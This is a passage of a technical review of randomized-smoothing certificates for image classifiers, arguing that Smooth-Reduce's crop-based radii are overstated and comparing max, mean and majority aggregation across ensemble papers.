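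With mean aggregation over crops, certified accuracy also fell unusually slowly as the radius grew. It normally falls steeply, because few pictures get a nearly unanimous vote. At σ = 1.0, standard smoothing fell from 50% at radius 0 to 21% at radius 1.0 and 7% at radius 2.0. Mean aggregation fell only from 57% to 49% and 44% at the same radii, and was still at 28% at radius 3.75, just below the limit of 3.81. Certifying a radius of 3.75 at this noise level requires all 100,000 votes to go to the same class, since losing a single vote reduces the radius to about 3.74. Mean aggregation therefore produced a unanimous vote for the correct class on 28% of the pictures, while standard smoothing did so on none.

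Joshi and colleagues attribute the gains to the crops acting as an ensemble. They argue that aggregation reduces the variance of the scores and raises the winning class's share of the votes. As evidence, they plotted how the scores of the two leading classes vary with the noise for a few test images. Mean aggregation raised the leading class's score, made it vary less and widened its lead over the runner-up, while max aggregation raised the score but hardly widened the lead.

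The histograms show that averaging makes the scores vary less, but adding separate noise to each crop would have this effect even if the crops were identical. With separate noise on 25 identical crops, averaging should make the radius about five times as large, as with 25 uncorrelated networks. The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1.0 are close to this fivefold increase.

| Standard smoothing | Mean over 25 crops, at five times the radius |
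|---|---|
| 44% at radius 0.25 | 48% at radius 1.25 |
| 36% at radius 0.50 | 41% at radius 2.50 |
| 28% at radius 0.75 | 28% at radius 3.75 |

This is indirect evidence that the experiments used separate noise for each crop, as in the pseudocode. If they had added noise to the whole picture before cropping, the crops would have shared most of it. A fivefold increase would then require the network's gradients on heavily overlapping crops to be nearly at right angles.

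### More crops, and equal numbers of network runs

On ImageNet, more crops helped mean aggregation at large radii. With the DDN network at σ = 1.0, going from 8 to 16 crops raised mean aggregation's certified accuracy from 54% to 55% at radius 0, from 42% to 47% at radius 2.0 and from 34% to 38% at radius 3.0. Max aggregation gained nothing at radius 0, 2 percentage points at radius 2.0 and 3 at radius 3.0. At σ = 0.25, neither method's accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point.

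Joshi and colleagues conclude that the number of crops has relatively little effect on max aggregation, and that averaging benefits from better estimates. Gains of two to five points on 500 pictures are modest, but trained networks would probably have gained less. When members' responses to noise have a correlation of 0.82, going from 8 to 16 members reduces the variance from noise by just over 1%, whereas it would halve the variance if the responses were uncorrelated.

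Joshi and colleagues tested whether the extra network runs alone explain the improvement. They gave standard smoothing 100,000 rounds and Smooth-Reduce 10,000 rounds with ten crops, so both ran the network 100,000 times on each CIFAR-10 picture. In their graphs, Smooth-Reduce still had larger radii and higher certified accuracy at all three noise levels.

The permitted error probability α was 0.001 for standard smoothing and 0.01 for Smooth-Reduce. Joshi and colleagues treat each crop as a sub-classifier with an error probability of 0.01. They prove that, if failures are independent, the probability of at least half of ten sub-classifiers failing together is less than one in a million. Independence is doubtful for overlapping crops classified by one network. The algorithm also performs only one statistical test, on the combined votes, so its permitted error probability is the α of that test,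 which is ten times as high as for standard smoothing. The higher α has little effect on the radii. With 10,000 rounds, it raises the largest possible radius from about 3.20σ to 3.31σ, still below the 3.81σ available to standard smoothing.

The test shows that the improvement doesn't come from running the network more often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the crops, because Smooth-Reduce averages ten noisy inputs before each vote and standard smoothing uses only one. Joshi and colleagues don't report a better control, which would add separate noise to ten copies of the whole picture, average the scores and count that as one vote. If this control did as well as Smooth-Reduce, cropping would contribute little.

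### Overlapping sub-videos

The paper extends the method to UCF-101, a dataset of short videos of 101 kinds of human action. The base classifier, a three-dimensional ResNeXt-101, splits each video into non-overlapping chunks of 8 or 16 frames, classifies each chunk and averages the scores. Joshi and colleagues trained it on noisy videos to make it robust to Gaussian noise. They note that no one had previously reported smoothing certificates for such models.

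For video, Smooth-Reduce first treated single chunks as crops, but accuracy collapsed. It then used overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames. The classifier averages over the chunks within each sub-video as usual, and Smooth-Reduce takes the mean or maximum over the sub-videos. The crops are therefore taken over frames instead of pixels, as they were in the image experiments, and neighbouring sub-videos share many frames.

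Both kinds of aggregation certified more videos than standard smoothing. Longer chunks helped, and so did longer sub-videos, especially with mean aggregation. But the certificates were weak. The classifier was about 86% accurate on clean videos, while its certified accuracy at σ = 1.0 was at most about 15%. A video also contains many more pixel values than a picture, so the same L2 radius allows a much smaller average change per pixel.

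Memory limits allowed only 10 rounds for choosing the candidate and 1,000 for certifying it. At the stated error probability of 0.001%, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 rounds certifies a radius of only about 2.3σ. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is training video networks to cope with noise, because this training often reduced accuracy drastically. The correct class's scores were also lower and more variable for videos than for pictures.

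### Computation and the missing adaptive attacks

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Smooth-Reduce takes more computation at prediction than standard smoothing, though it avoids training several networks. They did not study adaptive attacks, and they call constructing them and checking the certificates against them a complex research question. Their analysis also leaves out attacks that try to make the classifier abstain rather than give a wrong answer.

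A valid certificate covers all adaptive attacks, but testing a certified defence against them can still reveal a mistake in the certificate. The guarantee would be false if an attacker could change the smoothed prediction with perturbations smaller than the reported radius on more images than the permitted error probability allows.

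## When is a certificate computed from crops valid?

The radius that Cohen and colleagues proved applies to changes in the input that receives the noise. If the noise is added to the crops instead of the picture, the radius covers changes to the crops, and the size of the change it allows in the picture still has to be derived.

Let R = σΦ⁻¹(p) be the radius that the standard procedure returns, where p is the lower bound on the winner's share of the votes. What R means for the picture depends on how the noise reaches the k crops. (The operator norm of a linear map, such as cropping and resizing, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a perturbation.)

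| Where the noise enters | Certified radius for the picture |
|---|---|
| On the picture, before cropping | R |
| Separately on each crop, with one vote for the combined scores | R divided by the operator norm of all the crops together, which is up to √k without resizing |
| On each crop, but with the same noise vector for all of them | No general guarantee |
| On each crop, with a separate vote for each and an average of the shares at the end | R for the average share, divided by the operator norm of a single crop |

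### Noise on the picture, before cropping

When noise is added before cropping, the cropping is part of the base classifier. The procedure adds one noise vector z to the image x, takes the crops A₁(x + z), …, Aₖ(x + z), runs the network on each, combines the outputs, and counts one vote for the winning class. A pixel that appears in ten crops has the same noise in all ten. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies unchanged for any number of crops, any overlap, and either mean or max aggregation.

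The views then transform the noise as well as the picture. A padded crop of a noisy picture has a black border without noise, and enlarging a noisy picture blurs the noise. Enlarging from 32 × 32 to 36 × 36 with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones, weakens the noise by about a third and makes it similar in neighbouring pixels. These changes don't affect the validity of R, but they may affect p, because the network was trained with separate noise on every pixel.

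### Certified gains from flips and crops

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* reports certificates for networks with TTE, and these appear to use the valid order, though the paper doesn't state the order explicitly. Pérez and colleagues define smoothing by noise on the picture x, and write that they certify networks already equipped with TTE. Their pseudocode wraps the network in a module that takes one picture, produces the views and averages the scores. If this module is passed to the standard procedure, the noise is added before the views are produced.

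The tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, some with Gaussian noise and some with SmoothAdv, and certified at noise levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. Adding the views raised certified accuracy at every radius, for both kinds of training and all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose by about 10% with Gaussian training and 7% with SmoothAdv, without any retraining.

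At the same noise level, ensembles of ten separately trained networks raised ACR by 21% with Gaussian training and 3% with SmoothAdv. The views achieved about half that gain with Gaussian training and more than twice that gain with SmoothAdv. The comparison is loose because the architectures differ and because Horváth and colleagues measured each ensemble against its best member, which makes the ensemble's gain look smaller. Still, the gains from views are of the same order as those from an ensemble, and the theorem covers the procedure that produces them.

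Gains of this size are also plausible for views that resemble each other. If the mean margin stays the same, the radius grows only because the margin varies less with the noise. Ten views, the largest set in the paper, would then raise the radius by 10% if their responses to noise had a correlation of 0.81, and by 7% if the correlation were 0.86. Fewer views would need lower correlations to produce the same gains.

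### Separate noise on each crop

Suppose instead that the procedure cuts the clean picture into k crops and then adds a separate noise vector to each. The k crops, concatenated into one vector, form the stacked input, which has 25 × 3,072 = 76,800 entries for 25 CIFAR-10 crops. The network and the aggregation rule together are a base classifier for this vector, and every entry receives its own noise. The theorem therefore holds for the stacked input, and no change to it shorter than R can alter the prediction.

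An attacker changes the picture, though, and each change appears in several crops at once. A perturbation δ of the picture changes the i-th crop by Aᵢδ, so the stacked input changes by a vector of length

√(‖A₁δ‖² + … + ‖Aₖδ‖²).

Without resizing, a changed pixel appears in the stacked input once for each crop that contains it. If a pixel lies in all 25 crops and the attacker changes one of its values by 0.1, then 25 entries of the stacked input change by 0.1, and the total change has length 0.5. A perturbation of length r in the picture changes the stacked input by at most r times the operator norm of the stacked crop map. The prediction cannot change while this product is below R, so the certified radius for the picture is R divided by the operator norm.

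For crops that keep their original scale, the operator norm is √N, where N is the largest number of crops that share a pixel. It is √k if some pixel lies in all k crops, and 1 if no two crops overlap.

A linear classifier shows that the division is necessary. Its margin is the picture's distance from a flat decision boundary. Suppose the picture is on the correct side, at a distance of 0.1. We then take 25 views identical to the picture, add separate noise with σ = 0.25 to each, and average the margins.

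1. Each noisy view has a margin of 0.1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25.
2. Averaging 25 independent values divides the standard deviation by 5, which leaves 0.05.
3. The correct class wins whenever the average is positive, so p = Φ(0.1/0.05) = Φ(2) = 0.977.
4. The claimed radius is R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

But a perturbation of length 0.15 directly toward the boundary gives every view a mean margin of −0.05. The wrong class then wins 84% of the votes, so the smoothed prediction changes at less than a third of the claimed radius of 0.5. Dividing that radius by √25 gives 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. If the noise is added to the image before cropping, all 25 views carry the same noise, p is Φ(0.4) = 0.655, and R is 0.1 without any correction.

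The claimed radius grows with the number of copies, although copying a picture can't make a classifier more robust. With 100 identical views, the radius would be 1.0, and with 10,000 it would be 10 if one could compute the vote shares exactly. In practice, the claimed radius can't exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 votes.

Real crops differ, and how far R overstates the true distance depends on how similarly the network responds to them. Treat the network as linear near each crop, and suppose that its gradients, mapped back to the picture, have equal lengths and an average cosine of c. Separate noise divides the standard deviation of the average margin by √k, whatever c is. The distance to the boundary, however, grows only to the extent that the gradients cancel. Without resizing, the ratio of R to the true distance is

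√(1 + c(k − 1)).

For 25 crops, this factor is 1 if the gradients are at right angles, 3.6 if c = 0.5, 4.5 if c = 0.8 and 5 if the gradients are identical. Using separate noise thus amounts to assuming that the crops are perfectly diverse. Twenty-five separately trained networks would show a similar false gain if each received its own noise. In the same linear approximation, adding noise to the picture gives the true distance for any c.

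Adding stronger noise doesn't avoid the correction. Keeping the corrected radius at σΦ⁻¹(p) with 25 overlapping crops would require noise with a standard deviation of 5σ on each crop. Averaging would reduce the variation of the combined margin to that of a single network at σ, but only if the network could still classify crops under five times as much noise.

### One noise vector copied to every crop

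Equation 3 of Smooth-Reduce and the proof of its Theorem 3 both add a single noise vector to every crop after cropping. The theorem's argument fails in this case because it needs the distribution of noisy inputs around the original image to overlap with the distribution around the perturbed image. The shared noise changes all k crops in the same way, but a perturbation of the image usually changes them in different ways, because the same pixel sits at a different position in each crop. The two distributions of stacked crops then don't overlap at all, so the votes under one don't constrain the votes under the other.

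A simple detector shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a greyscale picture is black except for one dot with a brightness of 0.52, and the network's margin for the class "dot" is the brightness of the brightest pixel minus 0.5. An attacker needs to darken the dot by just over 0.02 to change the answer. The same noise vector, with σ = 0.05, is added to each of 25 crops taken at different positions. The dot is at a different position in every crop, so it receives 25 different entries of the noise vector. The average of these entries has a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives p = Φ(2) = 0.977 and a claimed radius of 0.1. This is five times the true distance, as with separate noise.

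The detector responds to an object the same way wherever it appears in the crop. Convolutional networks do this approximately, so the error can also occur in realistic cases.

Dividing by √k fixes this example but not all others. Suppose two crops have the same value at one position, and the network's margin depends only on that value. The margin alternates in narrow repeating bands, and is +1 over the first 70% of each band and −3 over the last 30%. Under copied noise, both crops always fall in the same part of a band, so the class wins about 70% of the votes and R is about 0.52σ. If the attacker shifts the value in one crop by half a band, one of the two margins is −3 in 60% of the rounds, which makes their average negative, so the class loses the vote. The bands can be arbitrarily narrow, so the true radius can be arbitrarily small. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but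 a certificate that assumes nothing about the network must still be valid for one that does.

Copied noise is harmless if all the views are identical, because it then amounts to noise on the picture. It is also harmless if the crops are unscaled and one linear function scores them all. The noise then shifts every crop's margin by the same amount, so averaging the margins doesn't reduce the shift, and R is never too large.

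### Smoothing each crop separately

One can also let each noisy crop cast its own vote, estimate the winner's share for every crop and average the k shares at the end. The theorem limits how fast each share can fall. Let s be the operator norm of a single crop, which is 1 if the crop keeps its original scale. A perturbation of length r can reduce the share pᵢ of the i-th crop to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − sr/σ) at worst. An average of such shares never falls faster than a single share of the same size would, because of the shape of Φ. If p̄ is the average share, it stays above one half for every perturbation shorter than

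σΦ⁻¹(p̄) / s.

This formula has no factor of √k, but it also gives no reduction in variance, because the noise in different crops never averages out before a vote. In the linear example, each of the 25 views gives the correct class 65.5% of the votes, so the average is also 65.5% and the radius is the correct 0.1.

When the crops differ, the certified radius lies between the largest and smallest radii they would give on their own. With σ = 0.5 and unscaled crops, vote shares of 0.9 and 0.6 would give separate radii of 0.64 and 0.13, and their average of 0.75 gives 0.34. The calculation needs no more network runs than standard smoothing, since one can pick a crop at random for each vote.

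According to Horváth and colleagues, Liu and colleagues were the first to combine ensembles with randomized smoothing, in 2020, and did so by combining classifiers they had already smoothed. Horváth and colleagues regard this as a different setting from their own because it doesn't retain strong certificates for individual pictures.

### Smooth-Reduce's radii after the correction

The pseudocode of Smooth-Reduce adds separate noise to each crop and combines the crops' scores into one vote. If the experiments followed it, the reported radii are distances between stacks of crops. Joshi and colleagues present them as radii for the picture, based on a corollary that restates the standard theorem for noise added to the picture. They also claim that resizing should not affect the radius. The correction below is this report's own calculation from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and it applies only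 if the experiments added noise as the pseudocode describes.

On CIFAR-10, the correction is the product of two factors. The 25 crops of 32 × 32 pixels all contain the central 28 × 28 pixels of the enlarged 36 × 36 picture, wherever they are placed, so overlap contributes a factor of √25 = 5. Enlarging a smooth perturbation keeps its amplitude but spreads it over 1,296 pixels instead of 1,024, which multiplies its ℓ2 norm by √(1,296/1,024) = 1.125. With ordinary bilinear interpolation, the operator norm of enlarging and cropping together is therefore about 5.6.

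Dividing every radius by the same number divides ACR by that number too. The reported ACRs, including those for standard smoothing, are implausibly high, but the comparison is still informative.

| σ | Standard smoothing, reported | Mean over crops, reported | Mean over crops, corrected | Max over crops, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.605 | 0.759 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.899 | 1.426 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
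| 1.0 | 1.185 | 2.665 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

After the correction, both aggregation rules are far below standard smoothing at every noise level. The same happens on ImageNet. All 224 × 224 crops of a 256 × 256 picture share its central 192 × 192 pixels, so if the attacker perturbs the resized picture, the correction factor is 4 for 16 crops and 2 for four. At σ = 1.0, this reduces the reported ACR of mean aggregation from 2.931 to 0.73 with 16 crops or 1.47 with four, compared with 2.204 for standard smoothing.

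The corrected values are lower bounds on the true radii because the correction assumes the worst case, in which the network responds identically to all the crops. If the crops' gradients had an average cosine of 0.8, the true radius would be about 11% larger than the bound, ignoring the effect of resizing.

The limited number of votes has a larger effect. No radius computed from 100,000 votes can exceed 3.81σ, so no corrected radius on CIFAR-10 can exceed about 0.68σ. At σ = 1.0 with mean aggregation, every vote went to the correct class on 28% of the pictures, and some of those predictions may be robust well beyond 0.68. Smooth-Reduce therefore certifies less robustness than standard smoothing after the correction, but this does not mean that its predictions are easier to attack.

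At small radii, the crops appear to have higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. At σ = 1.0, mean aggregation certified 48% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a claimed radius of 1.25 and 41% at 2.5. The corrected radii are 0.22 and 0.44, where interpolating between the published values for standard smoothing gives about 45% and 38%. A gain of about three percentage points is plausible for slightly shifted and magnified copies of a picture, and it is much closer to TTE's gains than to the original claims.

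The uncorrected radii also look too large when compared with the accuracy of other networks under attack. At σ = 0.5, Joshi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 58% at an L2 radius of 1.75. Standard smoothing of the same kind of network certified none of the pictures at that radius. A valid radius of 1.75 would cover every perturbation within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so 58% would be a proven minimum accuracy under that budget. Five of the seven adversarially trained networks in Pérez and colleagues' main tests had lower accuracy than this under AutoAttack, even though attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

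If the experiments used Equation 3 instead, with one noise vector copied to every crop, the theorem gives no radius for the picture. The reported results fit either version. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, mean aggregation certified about as many pictures at a given radius as standard smoothing did at a fifth of that radius, and the dot example shows that copied noise can also inflate radii fivefold. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with adding noise to the picture before cropping, which is the only version in which the published radii would need no correction.

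Nobody appears to have published a critique, reply or correction concerning these certificates. Joshi and colleagues submitted the preprint in May 2022, and its public record lists no later revision. Their project page has no erratum.

One could test the radii with an attack that takes pictures with a claimed radius above 2.0 at σ = 1.0 and searches for perturbations of length 1.0 that change the majority vote, using gradients averaged over many noise draws. At the usual error probability of 0.001, at most one certificate in 1,000 should be wrong on average, so even a few successes among the 500 test pictures would show that the radii are wrong. Repeating the experiments with the noise added before cropping would be more useful, because it would yield valid radii for the same network and crops.

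## Does taking the maximum or the mean over crops give the larger certificate?

When noise is added before cropping, the certificate is valid for any aggregation rule, so the choice between max and mean affects only p, the winning class's share of the noisy votes. Joshi and colleagues' theorem in favour of max aggregation is wrong. Mean aggregation certified more images in their experiments, but the noise probably explains most of the difference.

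### How each rule treats the winner and its rivals

Mean aggregation weights every crop equally, so if the scores are probabilities, changing one of k crops can change a class's average by at most 1/k. Max aggregation takes each class's score from the crop that scores it highest, usually a different crop for each class. Adding a crop can therefore never lower the score of the winning class or of its rivals.

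With only two classes, the rule has a simple form. Let aᵢ be the probability that crop i gives class A, so that B gets 1 − aᵢ. B's highest score is 1 minus the lowest aᵢ, and max aggregation returns A when

(highest aᵢ + lowest aᵢ) / 2 > 1/2.

With two classes, A and B, max aggregation depends only on the crops that give A its highest and lowest probabilities. If nine crops give A a probability of 0.8 and one gives it 0.1, the midpoint of those two values is 0.45, so max aggregation returns B. The mean over all ten crops is 0.73, so mean aggregation returns A.

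Max aggregation also needs scores that are comparable between crops, which raw logits are not. Suppose one crop has logits of 5 for A and 1 for B, and another has 7 for A and 8 for B. The highest logit is 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins, even though A leads by 4 in the first crop and B leads by only 1 in the second. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives 0.98 for A in the first crop and 0.73 for B in the second, so A wins. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by applying softmax before taking the maximum.

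Adding a constant to all of a crop's logits doesn't change which class has the highest mean logit, because it shifts every class's mean equally. But logits have no upper limit, so a single crop can still outweigh the others. If two crops favour A by 1.5 and a third favours B by 5, the mean logits favour B. Averaging the probabilities instead favours A, with a mean of 0.55, because no crop can contribute more than 1 to a class's total.

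### The theorem that max never certifies less

Joshi and colleagues claim that max aggregation gives every picture a radius at least as large as standard smoothing does. Their proof assumes that the set of crops includes the whole picture. In each noisy copy, the highest score for the correct class A over all crops is then at least the whole copy's score for A. Averaging over the copies preserves this inequality, and Φ⁻¹ is increasing, so the radius is no smaller.

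The proof covers only A's score, but a certificate depends on how often A beats every other class. Suppose the whole picture scores 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and one crop scores 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The maxima are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so B wins even though A's score, as the proof requires, hasn't fallen. The maxima no longer add up to 1 across classes, so a score above one half doesn't guarantee a win.

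The theorem assumes that both methods predict A, which is not true in this example, but it also fails when they do. Suppose the crop gives these misleading scores in 30% of the noisy copies and the same scores as the picture in the other 70%. Standard smoothing votes for A every time and certifies 3.81σ, the maximum possible with 100,000 votes. Max aggregation votes for A 70% of the time and certifies about 0.52σ. More crops would not repair the theorem, since each one gives a rival class another chance to get a high score.

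The proof also has a smaller gap, because it treats the central crop of the enlarged picture as if it were the original. Standard smoothing classifies the original, so even the inequality for A's score compares two different inputs. Adding the original to the set would fix this.

### The theorem about failure probability

A second theorem concerns mean aggregation. It states that if each of k crops fails with probability α, the combined classifier fails with probability at most

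e^(−kα) × (2eα)^(k/2).

This is a standard bound on the chance that at least half of k independent events, each with probability α, occur. The formula is correct for such events, but those events don't describe an attack on a smoothed classifier.

In CERTIFY, α is the chance that the sampled votes give too high a lower bound on the winner's share, but the proof treats it as the chance that a given perturbation fools a crop. A perturbation shorter than a crop's true radius never changes that crop's smoothed prediction, while a longer one may always change it, in which case the chance of success is 1 rather than 0.01. The attacker also chooses one perturbation for the whole picture, knowing all the crops, so successes on different crops are not independent.

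The argument also doesn't cover the extra radius that Smooth-Reduce claims. Let R be the combined radius and Rᵢ the radius of crop i. If R is larger than every Rᵢ, a perturbation with a length between the largest Rᵢ and R is outside all the individual certificates, and α places no limit on its success. The proof also replaces the mean with a majority vote and assumes the two are equivalent, but a single crop with extreme scores can make them disagree.

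Joshi and colleagues also state in their main text that the failure probability is at most α/k, and in an appendix that it falls in proportion to 1/k², citing Horváth and colleagues. But the bound in the cited analysis is proportional to the variance of the margin, so it falls no faster than 1/k.

If we certify crops separately and need all the certificates to hold, the error probabilities add up. With ten certificates at an α of 0.01 each, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Keeping the total at 0.001 requires an α of 0.0001 per crop, which with 10,000 votes lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to 3.11σ.

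### Three crops under max, mean and majority vote

Smoothing each crop separately allows a comparison of the rules without any dispute over the noise. If the crop maps have an operator norm of at most 1, a perturbation of length r leaves a class's share p of a crop's votes between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

To certify A against B, we combine the lower bounds for A and the upper bounds for B, and find the r at which they meet. Suppose three crops give A shares of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.08, and B shares of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.90, so the prediction on the third crop is wrong but has high confidence.

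1. Under max aggregation, A's score starts at 0.95 and B's at 0.90. The bounds meet when Φ⁻¹(0.95) − r/σ equals Φ⁻¹(0.90) + r/σ. The two inverses are 1.64 and 1.28, so r is half their difference, or about 0.18σ.
2. Under mean aggregation, A starts at 0.66 and B at 0.33. At r = σ, A's average is still at least 0.496 and B's at most 0.481. The bounds meet at about 1.04σ.

The mean gives nearly six times the radius that the maximum does because the wrong crop has only a third of the weight and already gives B nearly the largest share it can. Calculating the bounds crop by crop also enlarges the radius, since the simpler formula σΦ⁻¹(p̄), which uses only A's average share of 0.66, gives 0.41σ.

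A majority vote gives an even larger certificate in this example. Each crop votes for its own smoothed prediction, and A wins as long as two of the three still choose it. Each of the first two crops has a radius of (σ/2)(1.64 + 1.75), or about 1.70σ, so the vote has at least that radius, however confident the third crop is in B.

The order changes with the shares, as the next table shows.

| Shares for A | Shares for B | Max | Mean | Majority vote |
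|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.90 | 0.18σ | 1.04σ | 1.70σ |
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 | 1.52σ | 1.53σ | 1.56σ |
| 0.95, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.95σ | 0.51σ | None |

The maximum and the mean give similar certificates when the classifier is right on every crop with similar confidence. The maximum gives the larger certificate when one crop shows the object clearly and the classifier is uncertain on the others, which may happen with small crops but seldom with large overlapping ones. But one confidently wrong prediction removes nearly all of the maximum's certified radius, and the chance of such a prediction grows with the number of crops.

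*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) gives the majority rule for separately trained networks, under which the vote is robust if more than half of the members are individually robust and correct. It points out that the rule underestimates robustness, because an attacker needs one perturbation that fools enough members at once. If each member is vulnerable in a different direction, such a perturbation may not exist.

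### Why the most confident crop's certificate is not enough

Max aggregation over separately smoothed crops returns the class chosen by the most confident crop. One might then report that crop's own radius, but an attacker can change which crop is the most confident. Yang and colleagues derived the correct radius for ensembles of smoothed networks that use this rule. Let rᵢ be σΦ⁻¹(p) for each member, with a minus sign if the member predicts a different class from the ensemble. The ensemble's radius is

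(largest rᵢ + smallest rᵢ) / 2.

For the three crops with one wrong answer, the values are 1.64σ, 1.64σ and −1.28σ, which again give a radius of 0.18σ. Reporting the most confident crop's radius would overstate this ninefold. Whenever one member predicts a different class, the ensemble's radius is less than half of the best member's.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found the same mistake in published certificates. A cascade runs several certified classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first prediction with a certificate for the chosen radius. If none has one, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate. The following case shows why even correct individual certificates are not enough:

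1. At picture x, classifier 1 predicts "dog" but cannot certify it. Classifier 2 certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate.
2. At a nearby picture x′, within the certified radius, classifier 1 certifies "dog". The cascade never reaches classifier 2 and returns "dog".

Neither classifier broke its guarantee. Classifier 1 predicted "dog" for both pictures, and classifier 2 predicted "cat" for both. The cascade's answer changed because the choice of classifier changed, and no certificate covered that choice. The same could happen if a program certified crops one after another and returned the first prediction it could certify.

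Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for pictures like x′, and ran it on published cascades of up to seven classifiers. The table gives four of their 15 results, including some for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and budget | Best single classifier, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
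| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

The attack broke some of the claimed certificates in every test. The cascades' accuracy under attack fell below the certified accuracy of the best single classifier in only seven of the 15 tests, all on MNIST, although the paper reports that this happened almost always. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy stayed above that of the single classifiers, though a stronger attack might lower it further.

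As a replacement, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote with its own certificate. The certified votes for the winner must exceed the certified votes for any rival plus all uncertified votes. This is sound because a certified member cannot change its vote within the radius, so the winner stays ahead even if every uncertified member votes for the strongest rival.

They illustrate the possible gain with three classifiers that each certify 50 of 100 pictures. If exactly two classifiers certify each of 75 pictures, the vote certifies all 75. If all three certify the same 50, the vote still certifies only 50, and if no two sets shared a picture, it would certify none. In initial experiments on real data, they found it hard to improve on single classifiers. Overlapping crops would probably succeed and fail on mostly the same pictures, so a vote over them would keep their certificates but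 add few new ones.

### Weighted and max-margin ensembles

Yang and colleagues also compare two rules that resemble mean and max aggregation. A weighted ensemble averages the members' confidences. A max-margin ensemble returns the prediction of the member with the largest gap between its two highest confidences. With two classes, the max-margin rule is the same as max aggregation of probabilities, but with more classes the two can differ. For example, if one member gives cat 0.50 and every other class at most 0.05, and another gives dog 0.55 and cat 0.45, max aggregation returns dog and the max-margin ensemble returns cat.

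For two members, the conditions on gradients and margins are nearly the same under both rules. But the max-margin condition must hold for every pair of wrong classes, because the highest-scoring wrong class may differ between members.

Their direct comparison assumes that the members' confidences in the correct class are independent and follow the same symmetric distribution. Under these assumptions, averaging is better when attacks transfer poorly between members, and max-margin when they transfer well. The theorem doesn't settle the range in between. If the confidences are also uniformly distributed, max-margin is better once there are enough members.

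The last result depends on how the confidence scores are distributed. The bound for averaging contains the variance of the mean, and the bound for max-margin contains the variance of the lowest confidence. With ten members and otherwise equal conditions, the variance of the lowest confidence is about 3.4 times as large as that of the mean for normal distributions but 17% smaller for uniform ones, because the lowest uniform score tends to stay close to a fixed limit. The theorem also compares only lower bounds on the share of correct votes, so a higher bound doesn't prove a larger radius. Independence is a poor assumption for members that all receive the same noisy picture, let alone for crops of it.

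When Yang and colleagues combined three networks without their diversity training, the two rules gave almost the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, differing by at most 0.8 points at any radius.

The order of smoothing and combining can matter more than the choice between maximum and mean. Yang and colleagues show that, for two members, combining the outputs before the vote gives a larger radius than choosing between smoothed members if the combination is right often enough when the members disagree. The threshold is usually around two-thirds of disagreements. Suppose two members are right on 90% and 80% of noisy copies, and both are right on 72%. If the combination is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, it is right on 91.5% of copies and has a certified radius of 1.37σ, compared with 1.06σ for choosing the more confident smoothed member. This favours adding noise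 to the whole picture and combining the crops before each vote.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, propose two other rules for trained ensembles. One weights each network by its certified accuracy on separate pictures. The other takes the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs. For the three crops with one wrong answer, it would coincide with the two that agree. They report that the geometric median certifies more at small radii and the weights do better at large ones. However, they describe the computation as averaging log-probabilities, a different rule that lets one member rule out a class by giving it a near-zero probability, so it is unclear which rule produced the results. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* instead chooses weights that maximise a lower bound on p, which accounts for both the members'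 individual quality and their correlations.

### Why the mean did better in Smooth-Reduce

The gap between mean and max aggregation was far larger in Smooth-Reduce than for trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, mean aggregation certified 22 percentage points more than max aggregation at radius 1.75. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to bad crops that win consistently under max aggregation, causing it to abstain more often. But abstentions occur when different classes win in different rounds, and a crop that always wins would produce the same answer every time, resulting in a confident error.

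Separate noise on each crop would explain why taking the mean increases the radius roughly fivefold on CIFAR-10, but it should help max aggregation less. With two classes and 25 identical crops, each with independent normal noise on its margin, max aggregation depends on the midpoint between the highest and lowest margins. This midpoint has a standard deviation about 0.37 times that of a single crop's margin, so the radii for max aggregation should grow only about 2.7-fold.

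The CIFAR-10 results for max aggregation fit this factor. The following comparison is for σ = 1.0, with interpolated values on the right.

| Standard smoothing | Max over 25 crops, at 2.7 times the radius |
|---|---|
| 44% at radius 0.25 | 45% at radius 0.68 |
| 36% at radius 0.50 | 36% at radius 1.35 |
| 28% at radius 0.75 | 27% at radius 2.03 |
| 21% at radius 1.00 | 18% at radius 2.70 |

The match is not exact at the largest radius. Midpoints of extremes are outliers more often than normally distributed values are, so a nearly unanimous vote is harder to reach.

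The abstention rates are also consistent with this explanation. When the combined scores vary less, the same class wins more often, so taking the mean should produce the fewest abstentions and standard smoothing the most.

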